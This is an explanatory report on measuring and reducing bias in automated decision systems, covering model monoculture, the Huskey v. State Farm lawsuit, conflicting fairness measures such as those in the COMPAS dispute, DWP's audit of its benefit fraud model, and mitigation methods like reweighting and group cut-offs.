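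The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants on its own list. They measured the systemic exclusion rate, defined by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues as the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, the rate would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the rate was about 20%. If all the firms used the same model, it would be 75%.

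A high exclusion rate does not by itself show that anyone was treated unfairly, because it combines justified agreement with shared error. All the firms had the same job description, so 20 perfect recruiters would also agree on whom to interview and reject the same 75% of applicants.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models' errors are too correlated depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right, with independent errors. They then match on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra eight percentage points come from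 differences in question difficulty and can appear even if the models have nothing in common.

When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of answers with a baseline that allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their next experiment suggested that this baseline can hide real similarity. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if the models are all alike, a mistake they share looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity appeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models in the first set are independent or so similar that the method misses it. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

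The choice of baseline matters less to the people affected than it might seem. Suppose every model on the market misreads calls in a certain dialect. A statistician could attribute the errors to the difficulty of the calls and find no monoculture, but the callers would still get the wrong answer wherever they rang. The calls may be difficult only because the training data contained few people like these callers. The baseline matters more to an organisation choosing a second model to check the first, because it needs to know whether another model would fail on different cases.

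### Tracing a bias to one source

Hedden and Raghavan make another point in favour of monoculture that does apply to sorting systems. When a single algorithm determines the outcomes, an investigator can examine it, but a bias is harder to find and remove when the outcomes come from many algorithms or thousands of employees.

The lawsuit *Huskey v. State Farm* depends on this idea. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple insurance claims, which it pays quickly, from complex or possibly fraudulent ones, which it scrutinises more. Wynn and a white neighbour in an adjoining house both filed claims after the same storm in March 2022. According to the complaint, Wynn's claim took about three months longer and involved dozens more contacts with staff.

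The complaint also cites a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm paid 39% of white customers and 30% of Black customers within a month. It asked 46% of white customers and 64% of Black customers for extra paperwork. The plaintiffs argue that a consistent difference between the groups must come from the automated screening, because every claim goes through the same one.

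In its motion to dismiss the case, State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had not specified the algorithms and had merely asserted that these "somehow" affected Black customers differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), dismissed part of the case but let the central claim, disparate impact, proceed. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. To win, plaintiffs need to show a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. The judge accepted the decision to automate claims processing as a specific policy and found the link plausible. If thousands of adjusters had each used their own judgment, the plaintiffs would probably have struggled to name any such policy.

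A court deciding whether a claim is plausible has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so finding the claim plausible falls well short of proving it. The judge noted that nothing showed whether the survey had accounted for factors other than race, such as the type of damage. Some of the delay could also come from State Farm's employees, who deal with customers after the screening, although the plaintiffs call the algorithms the only plausible cause of the disparity.

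Tracing a bias to an algorithm also requires access to the algorithm. In February 2024, a judge overseeing the exchange of evidence said that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. The judge told the parties to identify the tools first. In January 2025, another judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure (*Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The exchange of evidence was still under way on 19 February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, which lists no winning party and no later ruling. More than three years after the plaintiffs sued, nobody has proved that State Farm's screening is biased.

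Courts sometimes order more disclosure. *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a Minnesota judge partly granted a similar request in March 2026. The plaintiffs accuse a different insurer of using AI to deny older people medically necessary care. The judge gave the insurer 21 days to hand over the required documents.

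## How bias is measured, and why the measures conflict

The homeowners suing State Farm have to show a statistical disparity between Black and white customers. But disparity can be measured in several ways, and a model that treats two groups equally on one measure often treats them unequally on another. Much of this conflict comes from arithmetic, so careful design can't remove it.

### Five ways to compare groups

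In the table, TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in one group. An auditor calculates a measure for each group and checks whether the groups differ.

| Measure | Formula | What a gap can mean when escalation brings help | What a gap can mean when it brings scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | One group gets less help overall, whatever its need | One group faces more checks overall, whatever its conduct |
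| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | People in one group more often get help they don't need, which others may lose | Innocent people in one group more often come under suspicion |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | People in one group more often go without help they need | Guilty people in one group more often escape notice |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The group with higher precision may have to be sicker to get help | The group with lower precision may face checks on weaker evidence |
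| Calibration | Share of people with a given score who need escalation | The same score stands for more need in one group | The same score stands for more guilt in one group |

A model that makes no mistakes can still fail a test of equal escalation rates. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B need urgent care, it will escalate 20% of A and 10% of B.

The two error rates measure how likely the model is to be wrong about someone who is ill or innocent, which is what a person who knows they are ill or innocent wants to know. A nurse or investigator who receives an escalated case wants to know how likely it is to be real, which is what precision measures. A hospital that ranks patients should usually worry most about false negatives, and a fraud office that wants to spare honest people should worry most about false positives.

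Calibration is a weak guarantee on its own. A model that gives everyone in group A a score of 20% and everyone in group B 10% is calibrated if those are the groups' actual rates. With a cut-off of 15%, it escalates all of group A and nobody from group B, not even its sickest patients.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as an escalation.

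| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended, according to the records) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both had accurate figures. ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly 60% of the people in each group who received one went on to reoffend.

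### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the disagreement later that year with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the base rate, and TPR is the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. The identity follows from the share of a group that the model escalates correctly, which is *p* × TPR. For each correct escalation there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the model escalates wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that should not be escalated, gives the FPR.

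If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for 1,000 people in each group, with precision and TPR both at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| People who should be escalated | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly escalated (60% of them) | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly escalated (40% of all escalations) | 80 | 40 |
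| People who should not be escalated | 800 | 900 |
| **False positive rate** | **10%** | **4.4%** |

If this is a fraud check, an honest member of group A is more than twice as likely to be suspected as an honest member of group B, only because more of the other people in group A are dishonest.

By the same identity, if COMPAS had equal precision and equal TPR for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Base rates therefore account for much of the gap ProPublica found, but COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raised the false positive rate for Black defendants further.

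Those base rates come from police and court records, so unequal policing may itself explain part of the difference between them.

Chouldechova's identity applies to a score with a cut-off, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by using the score itself. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that this doesn't work either. Let *x* be the average score of a group's members who should not be escalated, and *y* the average score of those who should. If a score of 30% really means a 30% chance, and likewise for every other score, then the group's average score equals its base rate:

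(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

Rearranging gives

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If guilty people's average score, *y*, is the same in both groups, innocent people's average score, *x*, must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. With *y* at 0.6 and base rates of 20% and 10%, innocent people score 0.10 on average in the first group and 0.044 in the second. This argument doesn't involve a cut-off, so moving the cut-off can't remove the difference.

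There are two exceptions. If the groups have the same base rate, they can also have the same *x*. If the model predicts perfectly, *y* is 1 and *x* is 0 in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions.

When groups have different base rates, an organisation can still choose which gap to accept, or accept a smaller gap on each measure. The table shows some of the options for groups A and B.

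| Option | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision and true positive rate | 60%, 60% | 10%, 4.4% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal error rates | 60%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 60%, 40% |
| Equal precision and false positive rate | 27%, 60% | 4.4%, 4.4% | 60%, 60% |
| Compromise | 60%, 60% | 10%, 7% | 60%, 49% |

Some of these options achieve equality by making some people worse off. The second row puts 50 more innocent people from group B under suspicion than the first and spares nobody in group A. The third spares people in group A, but the model then misses 73% of that group's real cases. Missing that many may be acceptable in a fraud check, but in an emergency department it would leave most of group A's urgent patients waiting. The choice depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Amsterdam had to make this choice for a welfare-fraud model,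 described in the next section.

### Testing whether one group faces a lower bar

The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which looks for bias using only the people an organisation selected. Suppose a fraud office investigates anyone who seems at least 30% likely to have committed fraud. In every group, about 30% of its weakest cases should then turn out to be fraud. If only 15% of its weakest cases from group B do, the office has been investigating B on weaker evidence. When escalation brings help, the result is read in reverse, because a group whose selected patients turn out sicker has probably had to meet a higher threshold.

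Arbuzov cites research on a male investor in startups. Among the startups that interested him, those led by women later did better than those led by men, which suggests that he had held the women to a higher standard. Arbuzov also calculates how large such differences can become, using an example in which the typical candidate has a 5% chance of success and the evaluator doubles one group's apparent odds, halves the other's and admits the top 10%. The admitted candidates from the underrated group then have an average 34% chance of success, compared with 18% for the overrated group.

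Organisations usually know how often *all* their escalated cases proved right, but this average can mislead. In the next table, the office treats both groups identically and investigates everyone whose chance of fraud is at least 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated people with a 90% chance of fraud | 50 | 10 |
| Investigated people with a 30% chance of fraud | 50 | 90 |
| **Share of investigations that prove right** | **60%** | **36%** |

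B's average is lower because A has more blatant cases, not because B faces a lower bar. Such differences can also hide real bias. If B had 70 blatant cases and the office also investigated 30 people from B who each had only a 10% chance of fraud, 66% of its investigations of B would find fraud. B would then seem to face a higher bar than A, although its bar would be much lower.

Looking only at cases near the cut-off avoids most of this problem, but not all of it. A noisy score overrates some people and underrates others, and a person at the cut-off is more likely to deserve their place if they come from a group with higher need on average. Arbuzov's formula for the difference in true need at the cut-off therefore has a second term when the groups' average need differs:

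(bias gap × reliability) + (difference in average need × (1 − reliability))

The bias gap is how much lower the model scores one group than the other at the same level of need. Even if this gap is zero, a group that is needier by 0.5 standard deviations on average will have cases at the cut-off that are needier by 0.1 standard deviations on average, assuming a reliability of 0.8 as earlier.

### What DWP found in its own model

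DWP analysed bias in its model for checking benefit advances, and released the 11-page internal analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, though DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP then committed to publishing analysis of bias in its automated systems, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

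DWP's assessment, published in July 2025, uses the two ratios described earlier, one for referrals and one for correct referrals. DWP treats the result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, reasoning that the model should refer a group more often if more of that group's requests turn out to be fraudulent.

| Group (compared with) | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | DWP's verdict |
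|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
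| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

DWP's test is not one of the standard measures, and it can give the opposite result to a test of equal precision, which compares how often referrals of each group are correct. The model passes DWP's test for couples, although its referrals of couples are correct only about a quarter as often as its referrals of single people. It fails for non-UK nationals, whose referrals are correct about as often as those of UK nationals.

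The result for couples deserves more attention than DWP gave it. If 20% of the referrals of single claimants are correct, only about 5% of the referrals of couples are. Couples would then face about as many mistaken checks per request as single claimants, even though they are referred less often. If the share for single claimants is higher than 20%, couples would face more mistaken checks per request than single claimants. The outcome test suggests that the model refers couples on weaker evidence, though the caution about averages applies here too.

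The model refers the youngest claimants 1.67 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the youngest are correct more often. By the same test, the model does not seem to apply a lower threshold for referring them.

Whether the model is biased against ill claimants depends on the measure. In 2024–25, it referred people who reported an illness much less often than others, so honest people among them probably faced fewer mistaken checks. But its referrals of ill claimants were right only about half as often as its referrals of others. The Public Law Project says the system discriminated against people with disabilities, but that complaint predates these figures, and reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law.

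DWP calls a ratio "notable" only if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. This keeps trivial differences in a large dataset from looking important, but it doesn't account for how many people a difference affects or how badly.

The department planned to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, so these ratios may no longer describe the model in use. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the Public Accounts Committee a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

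### Who decides what counts as correct

All these measures except the escalation rate compare the model's output with the truth, so a biased record of the truth distorts them. DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refuses the request. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from each of two groups, and 40 in each are fraudulent. If staff refuse only the fraudulent requests in group A, but refuse the fraudulent ones and 10 honest ones in group B, measured precision would be 40% for A and 50% for B. Prejudice against B would make the model look more accurate for that group. DWP's staff don't know which requests the model flagged, but they could still treat foreigners' requests more harshly. We therefore can't conclude from the near-equal precision for UK and non-UK nationals that the refusals were fair.

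Even careful investigators may disagree about what counts as fraud. DWP records an overpayment as fraud when it suspects fraudulent intent and as claimant error when it doesn't, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). When people misreport income from another benefit, DWP sometimes blames them even though its own records show what that benefit pays. The auditor would call these cases official error. Overpayments from failing to take such income into account came to an estimated £62 million in 2025–26. A model trained on these labels would learn DWP's view of who was at fault.

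Counterfactual tests avoid the need for a true answer, but they can't show which of the model's two answers was right.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit can give technical authority to a policy that was unfair from the start. Their main example is the care-management algorithm. They want auditors to record who chose the target, which alternatives those people considered, and why any proxy represents the real goal. These records wouldn't make the label fairer by themselves, but they would make it harder to pass off the choice of target as a technical detail.

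### Finding the cases that the model missed

To measure false negatives, an organisation has to check some cases that its model did not flag, and choosing them at random is the simplest way to make them representative. DWP does a version of this with a control sample that combines random low-risk requests and random high-risk ones "in equal proportions". The model's referrals are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the sample. That figure could not exceed 2 if half the requests in the sample were high-risk, so DWP must have sampled or weighted the two kinds in line with their share of all requests.

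That makes it possible to estimate how much fraud the model catches, although DWP doesn't publish the figure:

share of fraud flagged = share of requests flagged × (precision / base rate)

The last term is the 2.9. DWP withholds the share of requests that the model refers, but its age ratios limit how high that share can be. The model can't refer more than 100% of people aged 66 and over, and it refers them 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, so it refers at most about 2% of the younger group. Given the other age ratios, and because the 35-to-44 group is the largest, the overall share is at most about 4%.

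The model therefore flags at most about 12% of the requests that staff would refuse as fraudulent. Other fraud controls may catch some of the rest, and the estimate assumes that staff identify fraud correctly. Still, a model that flags very few people can be "three times as effective as random selection" and miss most fraud, so that figure is a poor guide to false negatives.

DWP uses random checks on a larger scale elsewhere. It samples five or six benefits a year to estimate fraud and error, and these samples covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. From them, DWP estimated that overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, including 6.8% from fraud. But these estimates measure money lost across a whole benefit, not a model's mistakes about each group. DWP has to infer fraud in advances from its wider statistics, and Schofield told the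 Public Accounts Committee that the estimate for 2024–25 ranged from £0 to £60 million.

### How many checks are enough

Random checks are costly because most of them find nothing. Suppose an office wants to know what share of fraud its model misses in a group where 2% of claims are fraudulent. If *r* is the measured false negative rate and *n* is the number of fraudulent claims in the sample, the 95% margin of error is about

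1.96 × √[*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*]

With 100 fraudulent claims and a measured rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. To find 100 fraudulent claims, the office has to check about 5,000 randomly chosen claims from that group. If it does the same for a second group and measures a rate of 30%, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so after 10,000 checks the office still couldn't rule out chance.

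Bias is even harder to measure for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, the office needs about 100,000 random checks across all claimants to get 5,000 from that group. It could instead check the group at a higher rate, but then honest members of a minority would face extra checks for an audit meant to protect them. The office can save some work by combining random checks on unflagged claims with its existing results for flagged claims.

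False positive rates are much easier to measure because honest claims are common. The same 5,000 checks would include about 4,900 honest claims. If the model had flagged 4% of them, the margin of error would be only about half a percentage point. The error that harms honest claimants is therefore fairly easy for a fraud office to measure. A hospital has more difficulty when urgent cases are rare, because its most harmful error is the false negative, which can be measured only on urgent cases.

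The 49.24 ratio for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1% of the requests in DWP's data. Claimants this age are also unusual because they can claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. DWP rightly advises caution about the exact number. But the result is in the same direction as the pattern for people aged 45 to 65, so the small sample is not a good reason to dismiss it.

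### When nobody knows which group people belong to

An audit by group also requires data on which groups people belong to. DWP analyses the answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of people answer them, and fewer than 70% of the claimants the model flagged did. A threshold like this is sensible because people who don't answer may differ from those who do.

A lack of data can look like a lack of bias. UK equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth, and still concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination. It also analysed nationality, which it said is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race. That analysis compared UK with non-UK nationals, which is too crude to show how the model treats people from any particular country.

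With data on only one protected characteristic, DWP could not examine combinations such as older women or young disabled men. Its comparison by age could also partly reflect other differences between the age groups. More complete data would help with both problems, but combinations are smaller groups, so the number of checks required would rise again.

### Choosing what to compare the model with

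A biased model may still be better than the process it replaced. DWP compares its model with random selection and with checking every claimant's circumstances before payment. Before it had the model, DWP required face-to-face appointments, which burdened all age groups equally. The model refers people aged 55 to 65 disproportionately often, but by the limit calculated above, it refers fewer than 6% of them. An honest 60-year-old is therefore probably better off than before, even though the model treats age groups less equally.

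Neither of DWP's comparisons shows whether the model is more biased than its staff would be if they chose the requests themselves. To test that, staff would have to pick some requests and the model others, and reviewers would have to assess them without knowing which were which, much as police in Los Angeles compared an algorithm's maps with an analyst's. The test would also need a standard other than staff decisions, because staff would always be right if judged by their own decisions.

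The comparison should also include the model's benefits. It has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Schofield says that over three years staff refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. He argues that wider improvements in fraud controls have prevented much more fraud indirectly. Ragnedda and Ruiu would weigh such savings against the delay, paperwork and appeals that a system imposes on claimants. DWP publishes the median delay for approved requests, but not how many honest people its model sent for checking.

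### The new model for Universal Credit reviews

By October 2025, DWP had deployed only one machine-learning model, the advances model, and had four others in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Researchers have warned that the model DWP is now testing for Universal Credit reviews could disadvantage some claimants (IBTimes UK, November 2026).

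Choosing a measure will be harder here, because a review can also find that DWP has underpaid someone. According to the National Audit Office, people missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion across all benefits in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, a sum that DWP leaves out of its fraud and error statistics. If the new model learns to predict only overpayments, a referral will mostly mean scrutiny, and false positives will be the main concern. If it also looks for underpayments, a group that it rarely selects could be missing out on money. An audit would then need separate error rates for overpayments and underpayments.

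A live test is a good time to collect this evidence. DWP could choose some claims at random, have staff review them without knowing how each was selected, and ask the claimants for the group data that the advances audit lacked. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked DWP for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic for claims that AI models had referred for investigation since 2023. According to UK Parliament's record, DWP gave no such rates in its answer, saying that its models do not refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

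## What reduces the bias, and what happened when it was tried

DWP responded to the gaps in its advances model by retraining it. New records help if the old ones were out of date, but if staff still make the same mistakes, a retrained model will learn them again. To reduce the bias, an organisation has to change something else. Researchers usually sort the options by whether they alter the data, the training or the finished model's predictions, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains. The table lists five common options.

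| Method | What it needs | What it can equalise | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | A better record of true need or guilt | True need among people with the same score | New data, and worse predictions of the old target |
| Reweight the training data | The group of each past case | Escalation rates, roughly | More missed cases in the group with more real ones |
| Add a constraint in training | The group of each past case, and control over training | Whichever measure the developer picks | Usually some accuracy |
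| Set cut-offs by group | The group of each new person | Escalation rates or a chosen error rate | Different treatment for people with the same score |
| Choose among equally accurate models | Many trained models and a large test set that records groups | Nothing exactly, but it can narrow a gap | Computing time, and the risk of picking a lucky result |

Changing the label is the only method that deals with a biased record directly. The maker of the care-management algorithm did this and reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same risk score, by 84%. The other four methods keep the existing labels. If caseworkers recorded honest people as fraudsters, a model's error rates can be unequal across groups even when they look equal on those records.

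But a better label is often expensive. To replace its nurses' triage levels, a hospital would have to pay clinicians to reassess old cases without knowing the patient's sex or ethnicity, and the clinicians might disagree with each other.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting keeps every label but makes some cases count for more than others in training. In the standard version, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, each case gets this weight:

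weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

P(group) is the group's share of all cases, P(label) is the share of all cases with that label, and P(group, label) is the share with both. If a label is equally common in every group, all the weights are 1.

The benefits office in an earlier example had 1,000 claimants in each of two groups and had recorded 10% of group A and 20% of group B as fraudulent.

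| | Claimants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, fraud | 100 | 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 1.5 | 150 |
| Group A, no fraud | 900 | 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.45 = 0.94 | 850 |
| Group B, fraud | 200 | 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.75 | 150 |
| Group B, no fraud | 800 | 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.40 = 1.06 | 850 |

The training program multiplies each case's penalty by its weight. Both groups then appear to have a fraud rate of 15%, so scoring group B higher no longer reduces the model's total penalty. This is an improvement, because the true rate in that example was the same in both groups, although at 10% it was lower than the weighted data suggest. The weights don't identify which of the 200 fraud labels in group B are false. If all 200 had been correct, the same weights would have hidden a real difference between the groups.

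Part of the appeal of reweighting is convenience. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that it works with any model that can take weights into account. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, reweighting can preserve accuracy better than altering labels or leaving out the group variable. But the survey warns that the resulting models can be unstable, and that the weights make it harder to see what data a model has learned from.

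*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the records are accurate and the groups really differ, using 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people each. In one version, 20% of the people belonged to a minority that had a condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%).

| False negative rate | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
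| Minority | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Majority | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| **Gap** | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

Reweighting greatly narrowed the gap, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more sick people in the minority, roughly 82 more for every 10,000 members. An audit of the gap alone would have missed this harm. The usual performance figures would not have shown it either, because overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. All six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried missed more of the minority's cases after reweighting.

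The reason is that reweighting pulls every group towards the overall rate. For a simple model that includes group membership as a feature, the change in a group's log-odds is

shift = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*g* / (1 − *g*)]

where *p* is the overall rate and *g* is the group's own rate. The overall rate in this simulation was 10.7%, which is close to the majority's 10% because the majority is larger. The minority's scores therefore moved down by 0.26 and the majority's up by only 0.08.

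In another version, the minority had the lower rate (7%). Reweighting then cut the minority's false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0, a trade-off many organisations would accept. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that records can undercount a group's cases, as they may for depression after childbirth among women whom doctors screen less often. In that situation, raising the group's scores may correct a harm. Before using the method, an organisation has to decide whether the difference in its records is real, which it can't do from the records alone.

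*FairBalance* (2021) gives a different set of weights, intended to equalise error rates. Each person's weight is the size of their group divided by the number of people in it with the same label. In the benefits example, the weights would be 10 and 1.11 for group A and 5 and 1.25 for group B, giving every row of the table a weighted count of 1,000. The model would then learn as if half of all claimants were fraudsters. Its scores would be far higher than the real probabilities, and the office would have to allow for this when choosing its cut-off.

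Some methods change the data more drastically. One method in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) edits the features themselves but keeps the members of each group in their original order. For instance, if people in group B have typically moved house more often than people in group A, the method adjusts the recorded number of moves so that it reveals less about a person's group.

### Constraints, group cut-offs and the choice of model

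A developer who controls the training can add the gap between groups to what the program tries to minimise:

total penalty = prediction penalty + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model makes mistakes in 10% of cases and has a gap of 8 percentage points in false positive rates, while another makes mistakes in 11% and has a gap of 2 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.108 and 0.112, so the program selects the more accurate model. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.14 and 0.12, so it selects the one with the smaller gap. λ expresses how many extra mistakes the organisation will accept for a narrower gap, so no formula gives the right value.

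The finished model doesn't need to know anyone's group, which is an advantage over group cut-offs. However, the constraint applies only to the training data, so the gap can return when applicants differ from the people in that data.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can reduce bias without changing the model. In an earlier example, a hospital's model scored everyone in group B 0.3 standard deviations too low, so a cut-off of 1.88 escalated 3% of group A and 1.5% of group B. If the hospital lowers the cut-off for group B to 1.58, it escalates 3% of both groups and picks exactly the people it would have picked with correct scores. This works because the error is the same for everyone in group B. If a model detects chest tubes instead of fluid around the lung, it ranks patients in the wrong order, and a lower cut-off escalates more of them without correcting the ranking.

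Two people with the same score may now get different decisions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates the underlying disagreement with university admissions, where equal treatment means judging every application by the same criteria and equal outcomes means admitting a diverse set of students.

Baumann simulated admissions in which past disadvantage had lowered one group's test scores. Forcing equal acceptance rates made the decisions less accurate as the disadvantage grew and widened the gaps on several other measures. Cut-offs that equalise an error rate do not require equal acceptance rates. Ionescu and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to reweighting but did not test them.

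An organisation may also find a fairer model without changing the data or the goal. Developers can train many models with nearly the same accuracy by varying the settings or the random starting point. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, notes that such models can give different results for the same person and can differ in fairness. An organisation would find it hard to defend using one model if another were equally accurate and had half the gap between groups.

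Ganesh and colleagues warn that training many models can be expensive and that the model that does best on a test may just have been lucky. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and the test measures each gap with a standard error of 3 points. If the measurement errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one model will show a gap of less than half a point in either direction. The developer therefore has to test the chosen model again on fresh cases. And if all 50 models learned from the same biased labels, all of them may be unfair.

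### What the law allows

All these methods except relabelling use data on people's group membership, and the law restricts that use. In the EU, *Article 4a* of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They may not pass the data on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI, without obliging them to look for bias. It also sets later dates for the Act's main high-risk duties: 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2030 for public authorities' existing systems. Even with permission to process the data, using different cut-offs for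 different groups could still count as direct discrimination. In the US, *Title 42* of the U.S. Code (2011) bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Elsewhere the limits depend on the characteristic and the setting, as *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) explains. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on employment law, treats even a neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That reasoning could extend to reweighting or to choosing among models. The opinion does not change the statute or end private lawsuits, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s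 Executive Order* argues that neutral methods with such aims remain lawful.

### Correcting a general language model

An organisation that uses a general language model can change the information it gives the model, change the instructions, or train the model further, but it can't reweight the text the developer trained the model on. The studies described earlier include a few tests of each of these three options, all from 2025 and 2026.

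Removing group cues worked best in the Boston triage records, where Guerra-Adames and colleagues nearly eliminated the average difference between men and women by making the notes gender-neutral and retraining their model. It is less clear how to remove a cue such as a caller's dialect, or arrival by ambulance when that reveals something about race. An organisation can at least leave out information that the task doesn't require, such as an employee's past performance when the model is grading a single call.

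Telling a model to ignore a detail is unreliable, as the housing and interpreter results for Qwen2.5-7B showed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gaps between groups in Lee and colleagues' small triage test of GPT-4o-mini, but other models might respond differently.

Further training on triage cases can also make a model more consistent, but if the labels are nurses' decisions, the model may learn the nurses' biases. None of these studies tried a correction on live cases, so it's unknown how well the improvements would last in a working hospital or call centre.

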